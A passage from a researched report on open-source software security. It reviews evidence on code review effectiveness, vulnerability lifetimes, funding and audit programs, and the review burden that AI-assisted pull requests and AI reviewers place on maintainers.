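
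These studies counted people who had edited a file, and those people may have read only the lines around their own change. Two studies of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, looked at reviewers instead. *An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) analysed 159,254 reviews. It found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had security experience, but files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable. However, *A security perspective on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli, 2016) found that Chromium reviews with more than two reviewers uncovered more security problems.

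Both results can be true. If a project sends its riskiest changes to more people, the reviewers will find more flaws in those changes and also miss more. Most kernel developers are paid, and Google leads Chromium, so neither project is a good test of volunteers.

### What people find when they review the same code

An experiment can avoid this problem by giving everyone the same program. The dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection* describes one in which researchers hired 30 people to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and most did poorly. Results varied widely, and people with more experience or education did no better. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so a maintainer who recruits more reviewers will probably have more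 triage to do.

Edmundson and colleagues published this experiment in 2013. They concluded that manual review could be expensive and impractical because it takes several people to find a vulnerability, according to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022).

Reviewers are also more likely to find a kind of flaw they recognise. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) tested 146 people on code that failed to check the data it received, as OpenSSL did in the Heartbleed bug. Of those shown a textbook version, in which an attacker can enter database commands into a form, 81% found the flaw. But 80 of all 146 participants missed their flaw on the first reading, so those shown the less familiar version must have done much worse. Many said they had been looking for other defects, or had found some and missed this one. Some found it once the researchers told them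 the code contained a vulnerability.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested a simpler instruction in *Less is More* (2022). They gave 150 people code with two vulnerabilities. Of those given no security instructions, 3% found the harder one and 21% found the easier one. Of those asked to look for security problems, about 46% found the harder one and about 62% found the easier one. Adding a checklist made no clear difference.

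Some people without instructions might have stopped after finding one vulnerability because they thought they had finished. The researchers therefore recalculated the results as if everyone in that group who found one had found both, and the instructions still appeared to help. It is less certain that the effect would last, because participants read one change after one reminder, while a maintainer may read hundreds of changes a year, nearly all of them harmless.

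### The effect of adding reviewers

These detection rates make it possible to estimate what a second or tenth reviewer adds. If each reviewer has a probability p of finding a flaw, each misses it with probability 1 − p. If they work independently, the probability that all n reviewers miss it is

(1 − p)^n

A reviewer without instructions finds the easier flaw with probability p = 0.21. Two such reviewers both miss it with probability 0.79 × 0.79, or about 0.62, so the chance that at least one finds it is 38%. The table gives this chance for all four detection rates.

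| Reviewers and flaw | 1 reviewer | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions, harder flaw (p = 0.03) | 3% | 6% | 14% | 26% |
| No instructions, easier flaw (p = 0.21) | 21% | 38% | 69% | 91% |
| Asked to look for security problems, harder flaw (p = 0.46) | 46% | 71% | 95% | 99.8% |
| Asked to look for security problems, easier flaw (p = 0.62) | 62% | 86% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

For the harder flaw, it takes about 20 reviewers without instructions to match one who is looking for security problems, and for the easier flaw about four. Few volunteer projects can find even four reviewers for a change, but any project can ask the reviewer it has to look for security problems.

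The figures for larger groups are probably too high, because reviewers on the same project often miss the same flaws. Suppose that in one project in three, every reviewer understands a flaw and has a 63% chance of finding it, while in the other two nobody would recognise it. The average detection rate per reviewer is still 21%. But ten reviewers would find the flaw in only about 33% of projects, compared with 91% if they were independent, and adding another hundred would make almost no difference. The people who read Log4j's new feature in 2013 were like the groups that wouldn't recognise the flaw, since few programmers then knew that JNDI could be dangerous.

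People who search separately may also find the same flaws. Ozment, in a dissertation on measuring software security, found strong anecdotal evidence that independent researchers rediscover one another's vulnerabilities. Google and Codenomicon, for example, found Heartbleed independently. The second discovery confirms the flaw but does not reduce the number still hidden.

### How much code gets any review

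The calculation also assumes that all n people read the code. In a 2015 speech about recent security failures in open-source software, Linux Foundation head Jim Zemlin said that "the eyeballs weren't really looking", according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015).

Imtiaz and Williams's data on the most downloaded packages support this. As well as measuring single updates, they checked how consistently each package's updates were reviewed. In 9.0% of packages, someone other than the author had reviewed all the traceable code in every recent update, while in 29.7% they found no sign of review in any update. Even careful projects skipped review for some changes, usually edits to settings or documentation, or code copied from another branch where it had already been reviewed.

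Coverage limits what extra reviewers can achieve. In the median update, 27.2% of the changed code had been reviewed. If a flaw is equally likely to be anywhere in that changed code, and one reviewer looking for security problems has a 62% chance of spotting it in code they read, the chance of finding it is 0.272 × 0.62, or about 17%. A second reviewer of the same code raises this to 23%, and adding more reviewers of that code cannot raise it above 27.2%. One reviewer who reads the whole update has a 62% chance of finding the flaw, but must read nearly four times as much code.

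### How long vulnerabilities survive

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the lifetimes of 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects, from the change that introduced each one to the change that fixed it. For most of them, a program estimated when the vulnerability was introduced by averaging the dates when developers had last changed the lines altered by the fix or neighbouring lines. Single estimates were often wrong by years, but across 1,171 vulnerabilities with known dates, the average estimated lifetime was only 117 days too long. The researchers therefore relied on averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities.

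The average vulnerability survived for about 4.1 years, and half were fixed within about three. Project averages ranged from 2.1 years in Chromium to 8.7 in tcpdump, a network tool, with Linux at 4.7 and OpenSSL at 7.1. Heartbleed survived for two years, less than the average OpenSSL vulnerability. These figures exclude vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

The lifetimes closely fit an exponential distribution, the pattern that results when the chance of discovery stays the same from year to year. With an average of 1,501 days, that chance is

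1 − e^(−365/1,501) ≈ 0.22

Among the vulnerabilities that people eventually found, one that had gone undetected for five years was about as likely to be found in the next year as a new one. A company can't assume that old code is safe because many people have had time to read it.

Average vulnerability lifetimes also rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think developers were probably adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they fixed them. Lifetimes could also rise if developers were adding fewer vulnerabilities and clearing out old ones, but then the share of young vulnerabilities should have shrunk, and the distribution kept its shape. The data end in 2020, before AI tools began to find flaws in large numbers.

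Some projects do seem to become more secure over time. Shi, Zou and colleagues studied 22 years of OpenBSD, an open-source operating system, and nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable, although their newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Firefox was also one of the projects in which vulnerability lifetimes had not risen.

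Newer figures cover kernel bugs of all kinds, most of which are probably not vulnerabilities. Kernel developers often label a fix with the change that caused the bug. Jenny Guanni Qu of Pebblebed, an investment firm, used 125,183 of these labels to measure how long bugs had lasted up to January 2026. The average was 2.1 years and the longest 20.7. The median was only 0.7 years, and developers found 86.5% within five years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*

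Qu also reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022, but much of this rise may not be real. The data omit bugs from 2022 that are still hidden, which makes recent bugs look short-lived. The 0% for 2010 also suggests that the records lack that year's quick fixes.

### Whether closed software does better

A company that keeps its code secret loses outside readers, but it can order its own staff to review every change. It is hard to tell which matters more. *Is open source security a myth* compares open and closed software by their CVE entries, as most such studies do. But a program may have many entries only because more people have searched it, as with OpenSSL after Heartbleed, or because its developers publish everything they fix. Alexopoulos and colleagues point out that silent fixes, which never become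 public, are more common in closed software.

Outsiders can't measure review coverage or vulnerability lifetimes in closed software either, because they can't see the history of its code. Open and closed software also overlap, since Black Duck found open-source code in 98% of the commercial programs it audited. The available comparisons therefore give no good reason to prefer closed software in general. A buyer would learn more by asking who reviews a particular program and how much of it they review.

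### Where one more reviewer helps most

Qu's kernel data in Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* give some idea of who finds bugs quickly. Qu identifies 117 "super-reviewers", who fix many bugs that other people introduced and catch them nearly twice as fast as everyone else. They made about 15% of all fixes in 2010 and about 30% in 2020–2024. Developers who fixed their own bugs took 0.88 years on average, about a third as long as other people took.

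Knowing the code well probably explains part of both results, and a project loses that knowledge when the author leaves. But authors may also notice the easiest mistakes while still working on the code. Two of the most active super-reviewers work on graphics drivers, where automated testing is unusually strong, so better tools may explain some of their speed.

Projects can also choose what their reviewers read. Meneely combined the number of developers, the number of changes and two measures of how people's work overlapped to predict which kernel files were vulnerable. The 5.3% of files flagged this way included 31.6% of the vulnerable ones. A reviewer would still have to recognise the flaws, but a project with one spare reviewer would probably gain more by asking that person to check those files for security problems than by attracting a thousand users who never read the code.

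## Have funding programs and paid security audits worked?

Since Heartbleed, companies and governments have supported open-source projects with salaries, grants for particular jobs, outside security audits, and donations. This money has paid for a lot of work, including finding and fixing many flaws, but there is little evidence on whether it has left projects with fewer serious flaws or helped keep maintainers from leaving. Most funders count activity, such as flaws found or people trained, and few compare the projects they funded with similar ones they didn't.

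The number of flaws found is a poor measure of success. OpenSSL's count rose sharply after it received money for staff, mostly because people were searching its old code, and a funder could have read that rise as either failure or success. A comparison group also matters, because money often arrives with publicity and new volunteers, as it did at OpenSSL.

### Salaries

After Heartbleed, the Core Infrastructure Initiative paid two of OpenSSL's developers. Technology companies jointly chose and funded critical software through the initiative, a project of the Linux Foundation (2015).

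A later program, Alpha-Omega, also spends much of its money on staff. It began in February 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft, and Amazon joined them later. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million. According to Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), its 2024 grants came to nearly $4.5 million and helped pay security staff at ten organisations, including the foundations behind Python and Rust.

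Most of these jobs went to security specialists, so the program mostly doesn't pay volunteers for what they already do, but it can still reduce their workload. Rebecca Rumbul, who heads the Rust Foundation, says in the report that three part-time volunteers used to handle Rust's security and could only react to problems. The grant let the foundation hire two full-time engineers, which she says greatly reduced maintainers' security work.

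Matteo Collina, who helps lead Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers, credits the paid engineers with doubling its security releases. But a project may publish more fixes because it works faster or because it has more flaws. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts over 400 projects, gives a more direct measure of results, reporting that in 2024 its team resolved every vulnerability before disclosing it. However, it gives no figure for earlier years, and all these accounts come from people whose organisations received the money.

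The jobs may also end when the grants do. Alpha-Omega found that organisations take a long time to start paying for security staff themselves.

Tidelift has paid maintainers directly with revenue from subscriptions it sold to companies. Its surveys compare paid and unpaid maintainers, but they can't show what the payments changed.

### Grants for agreed work

The German government launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 and made it part of a larger Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024. The fund looks for software that much other software depends on. It offers maintenance and development contracts that start at €50,000 and last 6 to 24 months. Its portfolio contains 187 projects.

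*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) tested what the contracts achieved. Domenech Burin works for the agency, so the study is not independent, but unlike most evaluations it has a comparison group. It covers 12 repositories from four of the fund's oldest projects: curl, Fortran, and the main package registries for Python and Ruby. It uses the history of 62 unfunded repositories with similar numbers of dependents and followers to estimate how active each funded repository would have been without the money.

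The study reports its results as logarithms. Its estimate for code changes is 0.8912, so funded repositories had about 2.44 times as many changes as expected (e^0.8912), or 144% more. The same conversion gives the other figures in the table.

| Measure | Estimated effect of funding | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| New problem reports and requests | +249% | Yes |
| Accepted pull requests | +175% | Yes |
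| Code changes | +144% | Yes |
| New pull requests | +138% | Yes |
| Closed problem reports and requests | +127% | No |
| Contributors | +3% | No |
| Releases | −48% | No |

The study covered only four projects, so it could easily have missed real effects. The estimate for closed reports, for example, is large but too uncertain to rely on. Domenech Burin treats even the clear results as evidence of an effect's direction, not its precise size.

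The contracts paid people to change code, so the increase in code changes mainly shows that they did the work. Curl's contract included resolving 122 known bugs, which helps its users, but the study did not measure whether any of the funded software became more secure. More new reports could mean that users were more involved or that maintainers had a longer list of problems. Domenech Burin concludes that existing contributors did more and that the money did not noticeably attract new ones. A project that depended on one or two people before the grant may therefore still depend on them.

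These four projects are also a poor guide to what a grant would do for an unpaid maintainer working alone. Daniel Stenberg was already paid to work on curl full-time. Projects that the agency had shortlisted but could not afford to fund would be a better comparison group, but Domenech Burin could not use them because they had not agreed to share their data with researchers.

GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund combines money with security help. In 2026 GitHub added $5.5 million in funding and Microsoft cloud credits, according to daily.dev's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. Earlier rounds had led to 191 new CVEs (public records of security flaws). Participants had also dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets, such as passwords that programmers had published by accident, and stopped over 250 more from leaking. Dealing with a leaked password removes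 a real danger, but the figures do not show how many leaks similar projects dealt with without the fund's help.

### What an audit buys

In 2024 Alpha-Omega gave $137,500 for two audits of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. One examined how its developers work. The other examined the code of bhyve, which runs several virtual computers on one physical machine, and Capsicum, which limits what a program can do.

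The security firm Synacktiv found critical flaws in bhyve, including some that could let an attacker on a virtual machine take control of its host. It judged Capsicum's protections robust but found one critical flaw in the kernel. FreeBSD's security team then worked on fixes, published security notices, and used the findings to plan how to avoid similar mistakes.

Alpha-Omega does not give the number of flaws, so readers cannot calculate what each one cost to find. For another audit, of the Ruby registry RubyGems.org, it gives the number but not the price. The firm Trail of Bits examined the registry's web application and the cloud servers it runs on, and reported 33 issues. One was high severity, seven were medium, and the other 25 were presumably minor. The registry's staff began to address each issue as the auditors reported it, and noted that most were not actual security breaches.

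Even with full figures, cost per flaw would be a poor measure of an audit's value, because the bhyve flaws could matter more to FreeBSD's users than dozens of minor ones. An audit also covers the code only as it was on a particular date, and developers keep changing it.

The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) arranges audits by independent experts, with funding from other organisations, including Alpha-Omega. In 2025 it published 24 audits and worked for almost 50 projects with money from ten funders, according to OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report*. This work produced 231 findings with an effect on security, or nearly ten for each published audit. daily.dev's *Tech leaders invest $12.5M in open source security* reports that OpenSSF completed more than 60 audits that year and fixed 52 vulnerabilities, less than one per audit. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that OpenSSF's auditors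 were worse, because OSTIF counted findings while OpenSSF counted fixes, and the two may have audited very different software.

Alpha-Omega also tried to check far more projects at once. One of its goals for 2024 was for the 10,000 most important open-source projects to be free of critical vulnerabilities. A contractor analysed over 9,000 packages and reported 75 bugs, 30 of them high severity. Alpha-Omega took this as a sign that open-source projects are "remarkably secure". That is doubtful, because Trail of Bits reported 33 issues in a single application and the servers behind it. A quick scan of thousands of packages probably misses much of what a close reading would find.

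Alpha-Omega admits it also failed to get thousands of projects to adopt better security practices. Maintainers of lesser-known projects, many of whom already worked nights and weekends, did not want "even more work". The report concludes that "adding money isn't a quick fix."

It had more success with personal contact. Maintainers of Apache Airflow, a tool for scheduling data processing, began talking to the people behind some of the 719 projects that Airflow depends on. They picked 16 of these projects to help first, and some soon improved their security.

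### Donations

Maintainers can spend donations as they choose, but few receive enough to reduce their hours in another job. In *How to Not Get Rich* (2020), Overney, Meinicke and colleagues searched almost 78 million GitHub repositories and found that 25,885 asked for donations. They also examined 817 npm projects on two donation websites that publish what each project receives. Over nine months, the median project received $55. About 70% received something, but only 5% received more than $1,000 a month, roughly the poverty line for one person in the United States.

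To see whether donations led to more work, the study followed 337 projects for nine months before and nine months after their first donation. The number of code changes had been rising slowly before the donation. It didn't jump afterwards, and it began to fall slightly. Maintainers closed problem reports faster at first, but the time they took had been growing by about 5% a month and kept growing. In the study's model, that time would have returned to its pre-donation level after about seven months.

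Only 16 of the 337 projects received more than $1,000 in total during the nine months after their first donation. The study is therefore good evidence that small donations do little to increase activity, but weak evidence about large ones. Projects that received more money were somewhat more active, though donors may simply prefer active projects. Projects that asked for donations and received none became less active, but they may have asked because they were already in trouble.

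Of 540 projects that published their accounts, 64% spent less than a quarter of the money they received. Overney and colleagues could not tell whether these projects were saving for a large expense, had no expenses, or had maintainers who felt uncomfortable taking the money. Donations may also help in ways that code changes don't show, such as by reducing a maintainer's stress or paying for a trip to meet other contributors.

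Donating has become easier since then. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) reports that 49,148 users could receive money through GitHub's own service in March 2026, up from 14,892 in June 2022. It also says there is little research on how such payments affect software.

The Open Source Pledge tries to get larger sums from companies. Sentry, which started it, gave $1 million in 2026, up from $750,000 the year before, according to Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026). Sentry sent $495,000 through thanks.dev, a service that works out which packages a company uses and pays their maintainers, and gave $305,000 to foundations and similar organisations. The rest went to critical packages in several programming languages and to individual developers and projects.

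Sentry gave several well-known projects, including the video tool FFmpeg, $5,000 each. Over a year, that is about $417 a month, which could supplement a salary but not replace one. A maintainer could earn a living if enough companies did the same, but these figures don't measure what Sentry's money changed.

### Whether funders can pick the right projects

To prevent another Heartbleed, a funder has to find the vulnerable project before the flaw does damage. The Core Infrastructure Initiative tried to find such projects with a census. In *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments*, Wheeler and Khakimov (2015) scored Debian packages for risk and published a ranked list of 428 projects.

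Nesbitt's *revisiting the 2015 open source census* (2026) explains how the census scored projects. A project got up to five points if nobody had contributed in the past year, and up to three for past CVEs. It also got smaller numbers of points for being popular, having no website, handling data from strangers, or being written in C, where memory errors are easy to make. The highest score was 13.

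| Project | Place in the census | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| libexpat | 1 | It received funding and now has active maintainers |
| rsync | 12 | Six vulnerabilities became public in early 2025, one rated 9.8 out of 10 |
| libxml2 | 148 | It went without the help it needed, and its only maintainer stepped down in 2025 |
| xz-utils | 254 | An attacker became a maintainer and added a backdoor |
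| sudo and polkit | Not listed | Serious flaws dating from 2011 and 2009 came to light |

Xz-utils scored six. It got one point for its single past CVE and five for being popular C code that handles untrusted data. It got no points for inactivity, because a tracking website had recorded five contributors in the past year. With no contributors, it would have scored 11, close to the maximum. Nesbitt points out that the five contributors were actually one person, and that Jia Tan's arrival would have made the project look even safer.

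Someone also read about xz-utils for the census and wrote that "a vulnerability here could be very serious" and that only a few people worked on it. The comment was right, but the census ranked projects by score. A funder who had read the comment could not have known that someone would attack the project years later, but helping Collin find a colleague in 2015 might have made it harder for Jia Tan to gain a role in the project.

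The census correctly described libxml2 as a widely used program with few contributors, but the money went elsewhere. The program's maintainer eventually refused to keep handling secret security reports without pay, because the work had become a part-time job. Sudo and polkit, which control what users of a Linux computer may do, never received a score because the census's selection method excluded them.

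Nesbitt thinks a security engineer assigned to each of the top 50 projects would have caught real flaws. This is probably true, but it doesn't show the ranking worked. Engineers might have found just as many flaws in 50 popular C programs from further down the list. To test the ranking, somebody would have to search equally hard in both groups.

Funders now have much more data and increasingly use records of which packages depend on which, as *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) notes. But newer scores have some of the same flaws as older ones, according to Nesbitt's *the mismeasure of open source* (2026). One dashboard showed 10,467 downloads in a year for curl, which has about 20 billion installations, because most copies reach users through channels that publish no counts. Scores also tend to leave out salaries and support contracts,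 so a project with a paid team can look unfunded. Several of these errors affect old C libraries at once, and those libraries are among the projects that funders most need to find. Sentry has begun working with researchers to pay the maintainers of packages missing from such tools.

Alpha-Omega looks for important organisations that could use the money quickly and can hire and manage security staff, and does not try to rank projects precisely. This makes grants more likely to produce results, but it favours projects that already have an organisation behind them. A volunteer who maintains a small library alone might need help more but be less able to use a grant.

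### The money that AI companies added in 2026

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money, which is meant to help maintainers handle the growing number of security reports from AI tools of the kind several of the donors make.

The sum would pay for about 90 grants the size of FreeBSD's, but Alpha-Omega wants to bring AI security help to hundreds of thousands of projects, which it can do only with shared tools and staff. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel maintainer, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem, but that OpenSSF had the resources to help maintainers triage the reports.

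Alpha-Omega has already reported one result from a related grant. A program for Drupal, a system for building websites, handled 256 security advisories in five months with the help of a paid security engineer. That is a lot of activity, but it does not show how many serious flaws remain in Drupal.

It is harder to estimate how much maintainers will receive from other announced programs. The Apache Software Foundation launched a $10 million AI initiative in April with a first donation of $1.75 million. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) counted at least five new industry projects within about two months. One of them, IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, had $5 billion of backing, but it is meant to serve Red Hat's business customers, so little of that money may reach volunteers.

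Many people who work on open source doubt that the recent wave of AI-driven attacks will bring it more help, though some people hope it will. Nils Adermann, a PHP Foundation board member, told Politico in November that people might "not care enough to actually do anything about it" (quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?*, 2026).

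Akrites, a coalition that the Linux Foundation announced in June, plans to help abandoned projects, which grants can't reach because nobody is there to accept them. Its members, which include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several banks and security firms, have promised staff and money. They will share a team that sends fixes to maintainers and acts as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages with no active maintainer. Akrites will still need the right to publish under those packages' existing names.

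## What has AI-written code done to the work of reviewers?

Few volunteers who maintain a small library alone receive grants, so most still review code in their spare time. Contributors can now use AI tools to produce a pull request in minutes, but somebody has to read it before accepting it.

### When slightly too many pull requests arrive

The numbers in this example are invented. A maintainer who has five hours a week and needs 30 minutes to review a pull request can review ten a week. If twelve arrive every week, the backlog grows by two a week and reaches 104 after a year.

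Two extra pull requests cause this much trouble because the maintainer had no time to spare. A maintainer who could review ten a week but received only five would fall behind only if submissions more than doubled.

The workload also depends on how quickly the maintainer can recognise a bad pull request. Suppose three of the twelve are worthless. If the maintainer can close each after five minutes, the week's work takes 4 hours 45 minutes and nothing is left over. If each looks convincing enough to need the full 30 minutes, the work takes six hours. AI tools are good at making a bad change look convincing. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, quote the developers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, who received AI-assisted submissions that were "well-formatted, looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did".

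### Pull requests to popular projects in 2025

Nobody has figures for open source as a whole. They are hard to collect because each project runs itself, according to a paper for the Association for Computing Machinery described in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* examined 294 popular GitHub projects that regularly receive outside contributions. The researchers collected 1.22 million pull requests and 0.82 million problem reports and requests from 2023 to 2025, leaving out accounts marked as bots. They fitted a statistical model to the usual weekly pattern in 2023 and 2024, projected that pattern into 2025, and compared the projection with what actually happened.

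| Difference from the projection for 2025 | Everyone | People who contributed more than once | People who contributed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests submitted | +6.80% | +6.91% | +5.84% |
| Share accepted | −1.06% | −3.45% | −18.18% |

The 18.18% is a relative fall. The model predicted that projects would accept about half of the pull requests from one-time contributors, and they accepted about four in ten. But these contributors sent only about 25 of the roughly 520 extra pull requests a week. Nearly all the rest came from people who contributed to the same project more than once, including the projects' own developers.

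The percentages are less exact than they look. One-time contributors sent about the expected share of pull requests, so the overall fall in acceptance should lie between the falls for the two groups, but it is smaller than both. The researchers analysed each series separately, which may explain the mismatch.

A cut-off at January 2025 also can't isolate the effect of AI. The researchers did not observe who used AI tools, and some contributors already used them before 2025. Other changes in 2025, such as GitHub's growth or a rise in job seekers, would show up in the same figures. Maintainers may also have become stricter with strangers, which would lower the acceptance rate even if the code was no worse.

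As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. They found no false effect on pull requests, which makes those results more credible. But they did find one on problem reports, which casts doubt on their finding that people filed 8% fewer reports than expected in 2025.

The study did not separate paid and unpaid maintainers, and its sample included many projects with company backing. One of these, Kibana, a data visualization tool made by Elastic, received 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. That rise of 181 equals about a third of the estimated excess for all 294 projects, so a few busy company projects may account for much of the increase.

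More recent figures on quality are encouraging. AI World (2026) looked at a million repositories and found that the share of pull requests naming an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The share that projects rejected fell over the same period. This fits the improvement Miguel de Icaza saw at SwiftTerm. However, contributors who name their AI tool may be more careful than those who hide it. Better code still needs review, so a maintainer can fall behind even if every pull request is good.

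### What reviewers say about the extra work

The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about AI (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Respondents estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three.

These are people's impressions, and the category includes both good changes written with AI and bad ones written by hand. Reviewers can't always tell whether a change was written with AI, since about one in five developers in the survey said they never mention using it.

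Large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their maintainers worried most about burnout, while those on smaller projects worried most about code quality. A volunteer with an obscure library may therefore have seen a smaller increase, partly because people who contribute for their résumés tend to choose well-known projects. This is only a guess, because the reported figures don't separate paid and unpaid maintainers.

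In Rahman and colleagues' survey of code reviewers, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. The researchers recruited some respondents from projects where AI agents were known to be active, which probably raises both figures.

Each review may also take more work. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If review time rose in proportion, the maintainer in the example would need about 33.5 minutes for each pull request and could review about nine a week.

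Some reviewers also enjoy the work less. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* quotes messages from a mailing list for people who mentor newcomers to open source. One mentor used to enjoy reviewing first attempts because the mistakes came from a genuine effort to learn, but now felt they were doing "free work for robots". Another could once tell from a patch what had confused its author, but found that AI tools now hid this. We can't tell from these messages how many mentors feel this way. But helping others is one of the few common motives that encourage volunteers to review, and it is hard to help people without seeing what they have misunderstood.

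### Project rules and their cost to newcomers

In early 2026, most of the popular projects on GitHub had no written policy on AI. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) searched the contribution guidelines of the 1,000 most popular active GitHub projects that met their criteria and found AI policies in 118. Of these, 92 allowed AI-assisted contributions and 26 discouraged or banned them. Sixty asked contributors to disclose AI use, and 88 required a person to check the work and take responsibility for it.

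Policies seem more common in the Linux Foundation survey, where about a third of projects formally allowed AI and one in ten banned it. The survey came later, and people whose projects had already debated the subject may have been more likely to answer.

In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) examined the reasons behind the rules. They combined Hora and Robbes's projects with a public list of AI policies, for a total of 209 projects. Of the 42 that banned AI-written contributions, 34 cited the burden on maintainers, 33 the quality of the code and 24 uncertainty about copyright. Because the public list includes many projects that object to AI, the share with bans is probably higher than in open source generally. Yang and colleagues studied 67 prominent projects and communities and found that a similar share, 14, mainly excluded AI-written work, while 40 allowed it under special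 conditions and 13 relied on the quality rules they applied to everyone.

| Rule | Example | Cost to newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI-written code | QEMU, which runs virtual computers | People who rely on AI but understand their changes can't take part |
| Disclosure of AI use | Ghostty, a command-line program | Honest people may face more suspicion than those who hide it |
| Agreement on the problem first | ESLint, which checks JavaScript code | They must wait for approval before a maintainer will look at their code |
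| A limit on open pull requests | Jaeger, which traces requests through large systems | They may have to wait for an earlier review before sending more |
| No outside pull requests | tldraw, the drawing tool | They can't contribute code at all |
| Beginner tasks without AI | LLVM, a set of tools for building programs | They must do these tasks themselves, but nobody with an AI tool can take them first |

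Bans and disclosure rules depend largely on contributors' honesty, because a reviewer often can't prove that AI wrote a change. A limit on open pull requests is easier to enforce, since it requires only counting. It also reduces how many pull requests arrive at once, which was the problem in the worked example.

Some projects trust people they know and check everyone else more strictly. Ghostty, for example, exempts its own maintainers from its AI rules. Robles and German found that only 17 of the 209 projects explicitly treated new and established contributors differently, but other projects may do so informally. Yang and colleagues describe Vouch, a system that requires an existing participant to vouch for newcomers before they can contribute. This saves maintainers from assessing every stranger but favours people who already have contacts.

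If most of the extra work comes from repeat contributors, rules for strangers also fail to cover much of it. In one of the biggest disputes, a member of the committee that leads Node.js submitted a 19,000-line pull request written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. More than 80 developers signed a petition asking Node.js to ban AI-assisted contributions.

The Zig programming language project bans AI-written contributions from everyone, mainly because its developers see reviewing a newcomer's first pull request as an investment in a possible future colleague. A weak first attempt can be worth an hour of a reviewer's time if its author learns from the comments and comes back. If the author only passes the comments to an AI tool, the project may get a usable change but no new maintainer.

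The ban also turns away people who would use AI to learn. Most maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to get involved, but more said newcomers needed extra mentoring than said they needed less.

Maintainers tend to prefer the defences that take the least of their time. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* surveyed 229 people who work on open source about which measures their projects were likely to adopt. Stricter automated tests were the most common answer, at 73%, followed by closing suspicious submissions without review, at 71%. Only 34% expected to share the sorting of submissions among more people, which would need volunteers with time to spare.

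The researchers warn that shutting out newcomers protects current maintainers but leaves fewer people to replace them. A project may still seem healthy for years, because newcomers take a long time to become maintainers. Their warning is plausible because many projects already struggle to find successors, but none of these studies measured whether the rules reduced maintainers' work or the number of newcomers who stayed.

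### Whether AI reviewers save work

Maintainers can also use AI. In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four used it to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. People who used AI estimated that it cut their review time by more than 40%. If the maintainer in the example needed 18 minutes for each pull request instead of 30, they could review 16 a week, more than the 12 that arrive.

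That would solve the problem only if the estimate is right and the number of pull requests stays the same. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool introduced by GitHub in February 2025 that comments on pull requests. A person then decides whether to accept the change. The study compared 689 maintainers who began using the tool with 1,902 who did not, mostly on Python projects. It did not record which maintainers were paid.

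After maintainers adopted the tool, they handled about 10% more pull requests than the comparison group, with about 14% more review comments on each. Some of the comments may have come from Copilot, but a maintainer would still have to read them. In the worked example, a 10% rise would take a maintainer who was just keeping up from ten pull requests a week to eleven, and they would have to cut the time they spend on each from 30 minutes to about 27 to avoid a backlog.

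Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month, then fell, eventually below the level in the comparison group. Submissions from automated accounts kept rising. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors welcomed the quick feedback at first and later left more work to bots. It is also possible that maintainers turned on Copilot because they already expected a busy month.

Copilot's reviews were associated with faster decisions on human contributions. At any given moment, a waiting pull request from a human account was about 4% more likely to be accepted if Copilot had reviewed it. The difference was smaller for larger changes. These figures measure how long pull requests waited, which may have little to do with how long maintainers spent reading them.

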